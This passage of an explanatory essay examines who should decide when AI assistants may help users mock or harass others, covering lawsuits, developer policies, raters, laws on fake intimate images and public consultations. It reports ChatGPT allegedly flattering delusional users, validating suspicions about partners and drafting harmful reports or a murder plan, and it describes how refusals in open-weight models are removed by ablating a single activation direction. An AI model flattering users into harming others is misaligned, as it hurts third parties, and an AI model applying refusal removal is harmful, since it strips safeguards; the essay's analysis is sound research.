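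The paper tests its conditions on opinion surveys, with social groups standing in for users and language models for companies. Combinations of more models matched each group's answers better, which makes the main condition more plausible for opinions. But the models were not competing, and the surveys involved no victims. The theorem is a good argument for letting people choose an assistant that suits them, but it gives no reason to expect the market to protect anyone else. A company that refuses to help with harassment may lose the customer.

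### Lawsuits over harassment

The closest case to this problem is a lawsuit that a Californian woman filed against OpenAI in 2026 as Jane Doe. The account of ChatGPT's role comes from her complaint, which no court had tested when the press reported it. According to The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions*, she says her ex-boyfriend used GPT-4o for months and came to believe he had found a cure for sleep apnea. (In April 2025 OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, but it kept the model in service.) When nobody took him seriously, ChatGPT allegedly told him that "powerful forces" were watching him.

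Doe's former partner first used ChatGPT to talk through the couple's breakup in 2024, according to Futurism's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Saying ChatGPT Unleashed a Vicious Stalker Against Her*. The complaint says that ChatGPT portrayed Doe as a manipulator and him as rational. He allegedly used it to make dozens of clinical-looking reports on her mental health and sent them to her family, friends and professional contacts.

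Doe also alleges that OpenAI ignored warnings. Its systems had flagged his account for content about mass-casualty weapons, and the company suspended it. An employee restored it the next day, although one of his chats was titled "Violence list expansion". When Doe reported him in November 2025, OpenAI called her report "extremely serious and troubling" but, she says, never followed up.

Some of the story does not depend on her claims about the chatbot. The Decoder reports that the man was arrested in January 2026, charged with making bomb threats and with assault with a deadly weapon, and later judged unfit to stand trial. The charges are not convictions, and they don't establish what ChatGPT contributed. His illness may explain much of what he did. NewsX's *AI Gone Wrong?* reports that OpenAI agreed to suspend his account but declined Doe's other requests, including one for information about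 threats in his chats. Those chats could show whether ChatGPT suggested the reports or only wrote what he told it to.

Doe wants the court to stop ChatGPT from writing diagnostic psychological analyses of identifiable people. This limit would apply to everyone, like those in Gârbacea's third group, and it would have blocked the reports. But it might also stop ChatGPT from telling a woman whether her partner's behaviour fits a pattern of abuse. A ban on diagnoses written for other people to read would still allow that answer.

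Two other cases involve a killing or an alleged attempt at one. James Gates, who survived an alleged poisoning in 2025, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *'She didn't act alone'* (2026). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises his claim that ChatGPT fuelled his wife's delusions about him and then wrote a "personalized plan" for his murder. OpenAI says it has banned the user and is cooperating with the police, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI*. NDTV's *Woman Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Encouraged Stalker Ex-Boyfriend To Harass Her* also describes the case of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother and himself in 2025. ChatGPT had encouraged his belief that she might be spying on him, but it is uncertain how far the chatbot caused the deaths.

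These cases involve people who were delusional or allegedly so, and they come from lawsuits and news reports, which select the worst outcomes. They can't show how often assistants encourage ordinary grudges, and none of the reports attributes the harm to a stored profile. Still, in each case the chatbot reportedly supported one person's suspicions about another without hearing the other person's side. A memory built from what the user approves of would make it easier for an assistant to do this.

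### When the assistant can press send

Doe's ex-boyfriend had to send the reports himself, but an assistant with access to his email could have sent them for him. In 2024 Kirk and colleagues already listed personalised products that read private emails and carry out bank transactions. They also warned that a malicious user could have a model write misogynistic comments to post online, or argue against women's rights on his behalf.

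Having to press send gives people a chance to change their minds. Suppose 200 angry people each write a cruel message, and half of them delete it on rereading. If they had all told an assistant to write and send the message, all 200 would have arrived. Whatever the real proportion, some people surely do reconsider, so an assistant that shows the user each hostile message before sending it would prevent some harm. It wouldn't stop a determined stalker, who would approve every message.

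An assistant that handles the user's messages also receives the replies. Most training data contain nothing from the target, but here the neighbour can write "please stop", and after that the user can hardly claim that she doesn't mind. The assistant shouldn't obey her as it obeys the user, because then she could also tell it to transfer money. It can treat her message as evidence that the user's standing instruction is hurting someone, suspend the instruction and tell the user why. A system that learned from engagement might instead count a furious reply as a success.

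A rule that an assistant must stop contacting anyone who objects would go too far. A landlord who has wrongly kept a tenant's deposit may object to every reminder, but the assistant can keep asking for the money without insults.

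## Who draws the line, and with what authority?

In practice, the developer is the first to decide when an assistant's reminders to a landlord become harassment, because the developer trains the model and writes the rules for using it. Raters, lawmakers, the public and the people who receive the messages also have some claim to decide.

### Developers

Developers publish usage policies, which tell customers what they may do with a product. Google forbids customers to use its AI to harass, bully or insult others, with exceptions for purposes such as art and education. Anthropic's usage policy and the licence for Meta's Llama models also forbid harassment and bullying. xAI forbids pornographic depictions of real people, and already did when users began asking Grok to undress women. A company can enforce such a policy by closing accounts, but only after customers have broken it.

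Rules for the model itself matter more to Daniel. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec has different rules for hatred and personal abuse. Users cannot override the ban on hateful content about groups protected by characteristics such as race, religion, sexual orientation and disability. In one example, a user who enjoys taunting a boy at school for being gay asks for new ideas, and the model should decline and offer jokes that put nobody down. The rule against abusing individuals is only a default, so a user can override it by asking for a roast.

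If the pupil's verse makes fun of Daniel's accent, the ban on hateful content may apply, since an accent often reveals ethnic origin. If it makes fun of his ears, he is protected only by the default and any other rules that apply.

OpenAI is stricter about political manipulation than about hurt feelings. Its model must refuse to write a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor, and no user can override that. OpenAI has since revised the document, but the August changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* (2026) mostly concern teenagers, false premises and the model's account of its own abilities. Mowshowitz found the ranking of instructions basically unchanged in October.

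In March 2026 OpenAI explained that it leaves so much to users because training models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It therefore has few unbreakable rules, aimed mostly at catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, breaches of the law and attempts to undermine the ranking of instructions.

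Sam Altman had made a similar point more bluntly in October 2025, when critics attacked OpenAI's plan to allow erotica for adults. He wrote that the company was "not the elected moral police of the world" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). He added that it would still not allow content that harms others, but applying that exception requires a moral judgement about whether humiliation counts as harm. Altman also compared the policy to R-rated films, according to 404 Media. But an age limit on films protects the viewer, so a similar limit wouldn't protect Daniel, who isn't the viewer.

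OpenAI was not elected to draw the line, but neither was the pupil, and he gets to decide about Daniel if he can override the rule. Anthropic leaves more to Claude's judgement, so Daniel's interests can count without any instruction from him, but the result is harder to predict.

The best argument for letting developers draw the line is that they can act before anyone gets hurt. But developers are not always open about where they draw it. In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal chatbot standards, which allowed the chatbots to write a paragraph arguing that black people are less intelligent than white people. Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Outsiders could not have objected to that rule earlier because Meta had not published it.

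OpenAI publishes its rules. It says that anyone at the company can comment on them, that dozens of employees have contributed text, and that staff from several departments approve the final version. In a comment under *On OpenAI’s Model Spec 2.0*, a reader points out that unless the company commits to continuing to publish them, it could start keeping the real rules secret without breaking a promise. The reader also wanted to know the rules for models that OpenAI uses only internally.

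The EU has partly closed this gap. According to Wikipedia's *Model specification (artificial intelligence)*, it uses a voluntary code of practice to ask companies to specify how they intend their models to behave, including which topics the models should refuse. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the code, but the companies still choose the topics.

### Raters and the firms that hire them

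Raters' verdicts go straight into training, but companies publish little about who the raters are. Conitzer and colleagues note that published projects have recruited them through online marketplaces and outside firms, including Mechanical Turk, Upwork, Scale AI and Lionbridge. OpenAI's 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, is one of the few to describe them. The company hired about 40 contractors, of whom 19 answered a survey. Just over a fifth of those 19 were Filipino, the same share were Bangladeshi, and about a sixth were American. Roughly three quarters were under 35.

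We can't tell from these figures whose standards the model learned, because raters follow instructions. In 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presented the first version of the Model Spec as guidelines for the researchers and AI trainers who work on RLHF. A rater in Manila who marks down the verse about Daniel may be applying a rule that someone in San Francisco wrote, and he may lose the work if he keeps ignoring it.

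Raters have some discretion in cases the instructions don't cover, such as comparing two harmless paragraphs in different dialects. A mixed group will probably use that discretion better than a uniform one, which is a reason to hire widely. But having discretion doesn't give raters the authority to set the rules, and most of them never asked for that authority.

Developers can also overrule raters after the fact. Conitzer and colleagues ask whether methods for correcting people's apparent errors could let someone deliberately remove inconvenient feedback. The same worry applies to any filter for malicious preferences. A company that wanted flattering answers about its own products could classify the harshest raters as spiteful, and nobody outside the company would see the discarded labels.

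### Legislatures

Elected legislatures have the mandate that Altman said his company lacks. They can pass laws that punish people, and anyone punished can appeal to a court. So far, their laws about people harmed through AI have dealt mainly with sexual images.

| Law | What it does | Whom it binds | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, amended in 2026 | Bans AI systems that make child sexual abuse material, or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent | Companies that supply such systems or use them professionally | Applies from 2 December 2026 |
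| US Take It Down Act | Makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones; platforms must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request | Individuals and platforms | Criminal part in force since May 2025, removal duty since May 2026 |
| US DEFIANCE Act | Would let people sue over AI-made sexual images of themselves | Those who make or spread the images | Passed the Senate in January 2026, stalled in the House |
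| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | Makes it a crime to create, or ask for, a fake intimate image of an adult without consent | Anyone | Offences in force since February 2026 |

Under the Take It Down Act, publishing a fake image of an adult is a crime only if the publisher intended harm or caused it, so a user who harms someone without meaning to can also be guilty. The image must also look real and show nudity or sex. A picture of a woman in an ordinary bikini shows neither, and users asked for bikinis in the 102 requests to Grok that Reuters counted.

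Under the AI Act, regulators can fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover for a prohibited practice. The ban on intimate images is too new to have an enforcement record. It also doesn't cover people who use AI for private purposes, so a stranger who uses it at home to undress a woman in a photo is subject to national criminal law instead. A 2024 EU directive requires member states to make spreading such images a crime by June 2027, at least where this is likely to cause the person serious harm.

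British law comes closest to dealing with the wish itself. Someone who asks for a fake intimate image commits an offence even if nobody makes it. Prosecutors must prove that the person shown didn't consent and that the requester had no reasonable belief in that consent, but not that the requester wanted to humiliate the person or enjoyed the idea. The definition of an intimate image is broader than the American one because it includes people in underwear, though it is less clear about swimwear.

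In December 2025 the British government announced that it would use the Crime and Policing Bill to ban tools designed to undress people. That ban doesn't obviously cover Grok, which does many other things. Ofcom's undecided case against X falls under an older law, the Online Safety Act.

None of the laws in the table covers the verse about Daniel. Laws on threats, defamation or repeated harassment can apply to text, but a single cruel poem usually breaks none of them, and in the United States a law against it would probably violate the constitutional protection of speech. Legislatures have left companies to decide what to allow for most of the writing a bully might request. This is reasonable, because the police would be poorly suited to judging classroom poems.

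Legislatures also disagree with one another, and some write contempt into law. Russia, for example, punishes favourable portrayals of gay relationships. If a developer let each country's legislature draw the line, its assistant in Russia would refuse to write a kind story about a gay couple.

### Asking the public

Some developers have asked the public to help write a model's rules. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, had about 1,000 Americans suggest principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting list. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), found that this model showed less bias on nine social dimensions than one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and did equally well on tests of language, mathematics, helpfulness and harmlessness. So ordinary people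 can write workable rules, and a model trained on them may treat some groups more fairly than one trained on experts' rules.

OpenAI has consulted people more often, but with less commitment to following the results. In June 2023, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, 1,000 Americans ranked and submitted ideas for making AI safe. They wanted regulation, and cared more about good governance than about any particular risk. OpenAI agreed to consider the findings and respond to them, but not to follow them. In early 2025 it reviewed proposed rules with about 1,000 more people. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) compared its Model Spec with the views of over 1,000 people worldwide, who largely agreed with it. Where they disagreed, OpenAI decided which changes to make. It made some, put off others and rejected some as wrong in principle or impractical.

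In a January 2026 follow-up, OpenAI recorded how strongly participants felt, which raters' comparisons don't show. It gave participants criteria for a good answer and asked them to rate each from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could add their own criteria, but no other participant saw these. If a woman with Daniel's accent had written that an assistant should never mimic accents, only she would have rated that criterion.

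People rating statements on a scale up to 10 can give everything a 10. OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* describes a project that instead gave people a limited number of voting tokens to spread over many statements. Someone who puts all her tokens on a rule against mocking accents has none left for anything else, so she can't claim to care strongly about everything. A determined bully can also put all their tokens on one statement. Other teams in the programme found that opinion often changed from one day to the next, and that people with poor internet access were hard to reach.

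Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, analysed 1,500 people's answers to an open survey question about how an AI should behave. The respondents were born or living in 75 countries, and their answers, written in late 2023, averaged 40 words. Almost half asked for truthfulness, 22% for politeness, 21% for safety (which included not helping people to hurt others), and 12% for fairness or an end to discrimination.

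Only 162 people, or 11%, mentioned restrictions on what an AI may say. Of those, 106 wanted restrictions, 38 rejected them, and 18 had mixed feelings. Supporters gave much the same reasons as people who asked for safety. Opponents complained of censorship, and one wanted assistants to allow what he called "supposed 'hate speech'". An AI had flagged fiction written by some of those with mixed feelings. One participant, who objected to refusals in general, had wanted to rehearse coming out to a transphobic parent, but the AI refused to play the parent.

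These numbers don't establish where the line should go. Nearly nine in ten people didn't mention the subject, and the survey had no question about what an AI may write about somebody else. The answers were also sorted roughly, since two people who coded the same sample agreed only moderately (0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). All the participants were English-speaking online workers, and Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out that the sample had little coverage of Africa, South America or Asia despite the number of countries.

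But the study shows that a single rule will leave many people dissatisfied. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) also found wide variation in preferences among 15,000 participants in representative samples from five countries. Disagreement about style is a good reason to let users choose an assistant's style, but a poor reason to let them choose how it treats Daniel.

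### May a majority vote for contempt?

Suppose a consultation asked whether assistants may mock accents like Daniel's, and 60% said yes. Anthropic's 2023 exercise had a partial safeguard against such results. Software sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and the organisers ranked each statement by what they called group-aware consensus, which is the share of each group that agrees, multiplied together:

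G = p₁ × p₂ × …

Suppose a population is split into groups of 85% and 15%, and 70% of the large group but only 5% of the small one would allow the mockery. Overall support is 60%, but G is 0.70 × 0.05, or 0.035. A rule against mocking private people, with 55% support in the large group and 90% in the small one, also has 60% support overall. Its G is about 0.50, so it ranks far above the other statement.

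The method protects only people who form a group in the data. If two participants in a thousand share Daniel's accent, the software won't identify them as a group. It also protects any group that votes together, whatever its opinions. A group that despised gay couples could push down a statement about treating them with respect.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a good case for letting majorities settle disputes, even about rights. He argues that people disagree in good faith about what rights require, and that a vote gives each person's view equal weight, while a constitutional court leaves the question to a few judges. An AI developer's policy staff are like those judges, except that they weren't appointed through a public process. Anyone who takes the decision away from voters should be able to answer Waldron's argument.

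Waldron's case depends on conditions that a company's survey doesn't meet. He assumes working elections and legislatures, and a society whose members mostly take minority rights seriously. Daniel's family can lobby a legislature, campaign and try again after the next election, but they can't find out who is taking part in a survey of a thousand strangers. Waldron also defends laws against hate speech, because such speech undermines people's assurance that others will treat them as equals.

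Equal treatment also gives a vote its authority. If people outvote Daniel on how often an assistant should swear, he has to put up with a style he dislikes, as everyone does sometimes. But if they vote to let assistants treat people like him with contempt, they deny him the equality that gives their vote its authority, and they don't have to endure the contempt themselves. A majority may reasonably vote on where teasing ends and contempt begins, because that is a matter of judgement, but it has no good claim to permit what it recognises as contempt.

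### Who gets a vote

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, lists three decisions that designers must make before an AI system based on society's combined values can produce a result: who counts as a member of society (standing), how to find out what each member thinks (measurement), and how to combine the answers (aggregation).

Suppose a school wants its community to decide whether its assistant may write verses about classmates, and 200 of 300 pupils and 100 of 400 parents are in favour. The proposal passes by 200 to 100 if only pupils vote, but fails by 300 to 400 if parents vote too. The wording also matters, since "Should pupils be free to write funny verses?" will get more support than "Should the assistant help pupils mock a classmate?" The threshold matters too, because the pupils' two-thirds majority is enough under simple majority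 rule but not if the school requires 70%.

The school can't hold a vote to settle who gets to vote, because it would first have to decide who could take part in that vote. Baum concludes that these decisions can't be based on society's values, because they determine what the system will take society's values to be. Each decision needs its own ethical justification.

Dishonest designers can use the same decisions to rig the result, by granting standing only to their allies, asking loaded questions, or drawing group boundaries to suit themselves. In Baum's most extreme example, someone kills everybody who disagrees with him, and an AI that follows the values of everyone alive then does as he wishes. Baum doesn't think every attempt to change the outcome is wrong, since moral education also changes what people value. So designers also need a standard for telling acceptable influence from abuse.

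His argument applies to developers who never hold a consultation. A company that trains on its customers' likes gives standing to those customers but not to the people they write about. Whether it sets k at zero for malicious wishes or leaves it at one, it is making a decision about aggregation. No starting point is neutral, but some are better than others. Daniel can ask why someone harmed by a verse has no say about it, and "you aren't a customer" is a bad answer. It is much easier to answer a bully who complains that the rule ignored his pleasure in Daniel's misery.

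### The targets

Targets know things that the others who might draw the line don't, such as which joke about his stammer a man has heard every day since he was six. They are also the only people with a reason to keep pressing after everybody else has lost interest. Most of their current power comes after the harm. The Take It Down Act gives them a right to have an intimate picture posted without their consent removed, and the DEFIANCE Act would let them sue without waiting for a prosecutor.

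A right to complain helps only if the target finds out and somebody answers. By their own accounts, Maddie got no answer from X and Jane Doe got no follow-up from OpenAI. A woman whose likeness appears in a private chat will usually never know. Removal within two days also leaves a picture a long time to circulate, although it is much better than no removal.

Consent rules apply earlier. British law on fake intimate images makes the target's consent decisive. This works because almost nobody has a legitimate need for a sexual image of someone who objects to it. Requiring consent for criticism would let wrongdoers veto it, as they could under Cederborg's proposal. A developer could therefore require consent for sexual depictions and for jokes about a private person's body, disability or grief, but not for complaints or reports of what somebody has done.

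Developers could also include targets when they write the rules. Conitzer and colleagues suggest that the people a system affects might elect representatives or delegate their say to someone they trust. An ordinary representative sample would include few targets. If one adult in 200 has had someone make a fake sexual picture of them, a panel of 1,000 adults would include about five, too few to change most votes. A developer that wanted to learn from targets would have to recruit them deliberately and give them some power, such as the right to send a rule back for reconsideration.

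Choosing who speaks for a group is difficult too. A campaigner against racism may not share the tastes of the people he represents, for example about whether a chatbot should use their dialect. Members of a group also disagree about which jokes are acceptable. These differences are a reason to recruit several people from each group.

### Models that anyone can alter

All these arrangements assume that somebody controls the model. Meta, DeepSeek, Xiaomi and others publish some models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can run such a model privately and change it.

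Removing a model's refusals can be simple. For *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi, Obeso and colleagues recorded the internal activity of 13 open chat models while they read harmful and harmless requests. A model's activity at any point is a long list of numbers, x. The difference between the average list for harmful requests and the average for harmless ones gives a direction, r, which the researchers scaled to length one. They then removed that direction from the model's activity:

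x′ = x − r(r · x)

Here r · x measures how far the activity points in the direction of refusal. With that component removed, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests, and most of their other abilities barely changed. The same edit can be made permanently in the weights without further training. The models date from 2024, and developers have since looked for ways to make refusals harder to remove, but someone who has the weights can keep trying to remove them.

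People also adapt open image models to particular targets. Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt reported in *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) that they found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants for making pictures of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022. Of the variants, 96% depicted women, and many were evidently meant for making sexual images. Making a variant could take as few as 20 pictures and 15 minutes on an ordinary computer. The download count doesn't measure how many pictures people made, and one user may download many variants.

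Open weights help people who are badly served by a company's limits on its AI. If an assistant refuses to write a novelist's torture scene, the novelist can use another model, and so can the participant who wanted to rehearse coming out. No company's policy staff can then decide for everyone what people may write. But each user who runs an altered model becomes the only person with standing, in Baum's term, and a bully will give his own wish to harm someone full weight.

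Lines drawn by large companies can still be useful. Tools for undressing people in photos had existed for years, yet the Grok surge came only after X made editing possible with one click. Most of the users who joined in had apparently not looked for another tool. A determined stalker will look for one, so developers' rules mostly restrain people whose wish is weak. Laws that bind individuals are better suited to determined users, since the British offence is the same whichever model someone uses, but the police will rarely learn of a picture that never leaves the user's computer.
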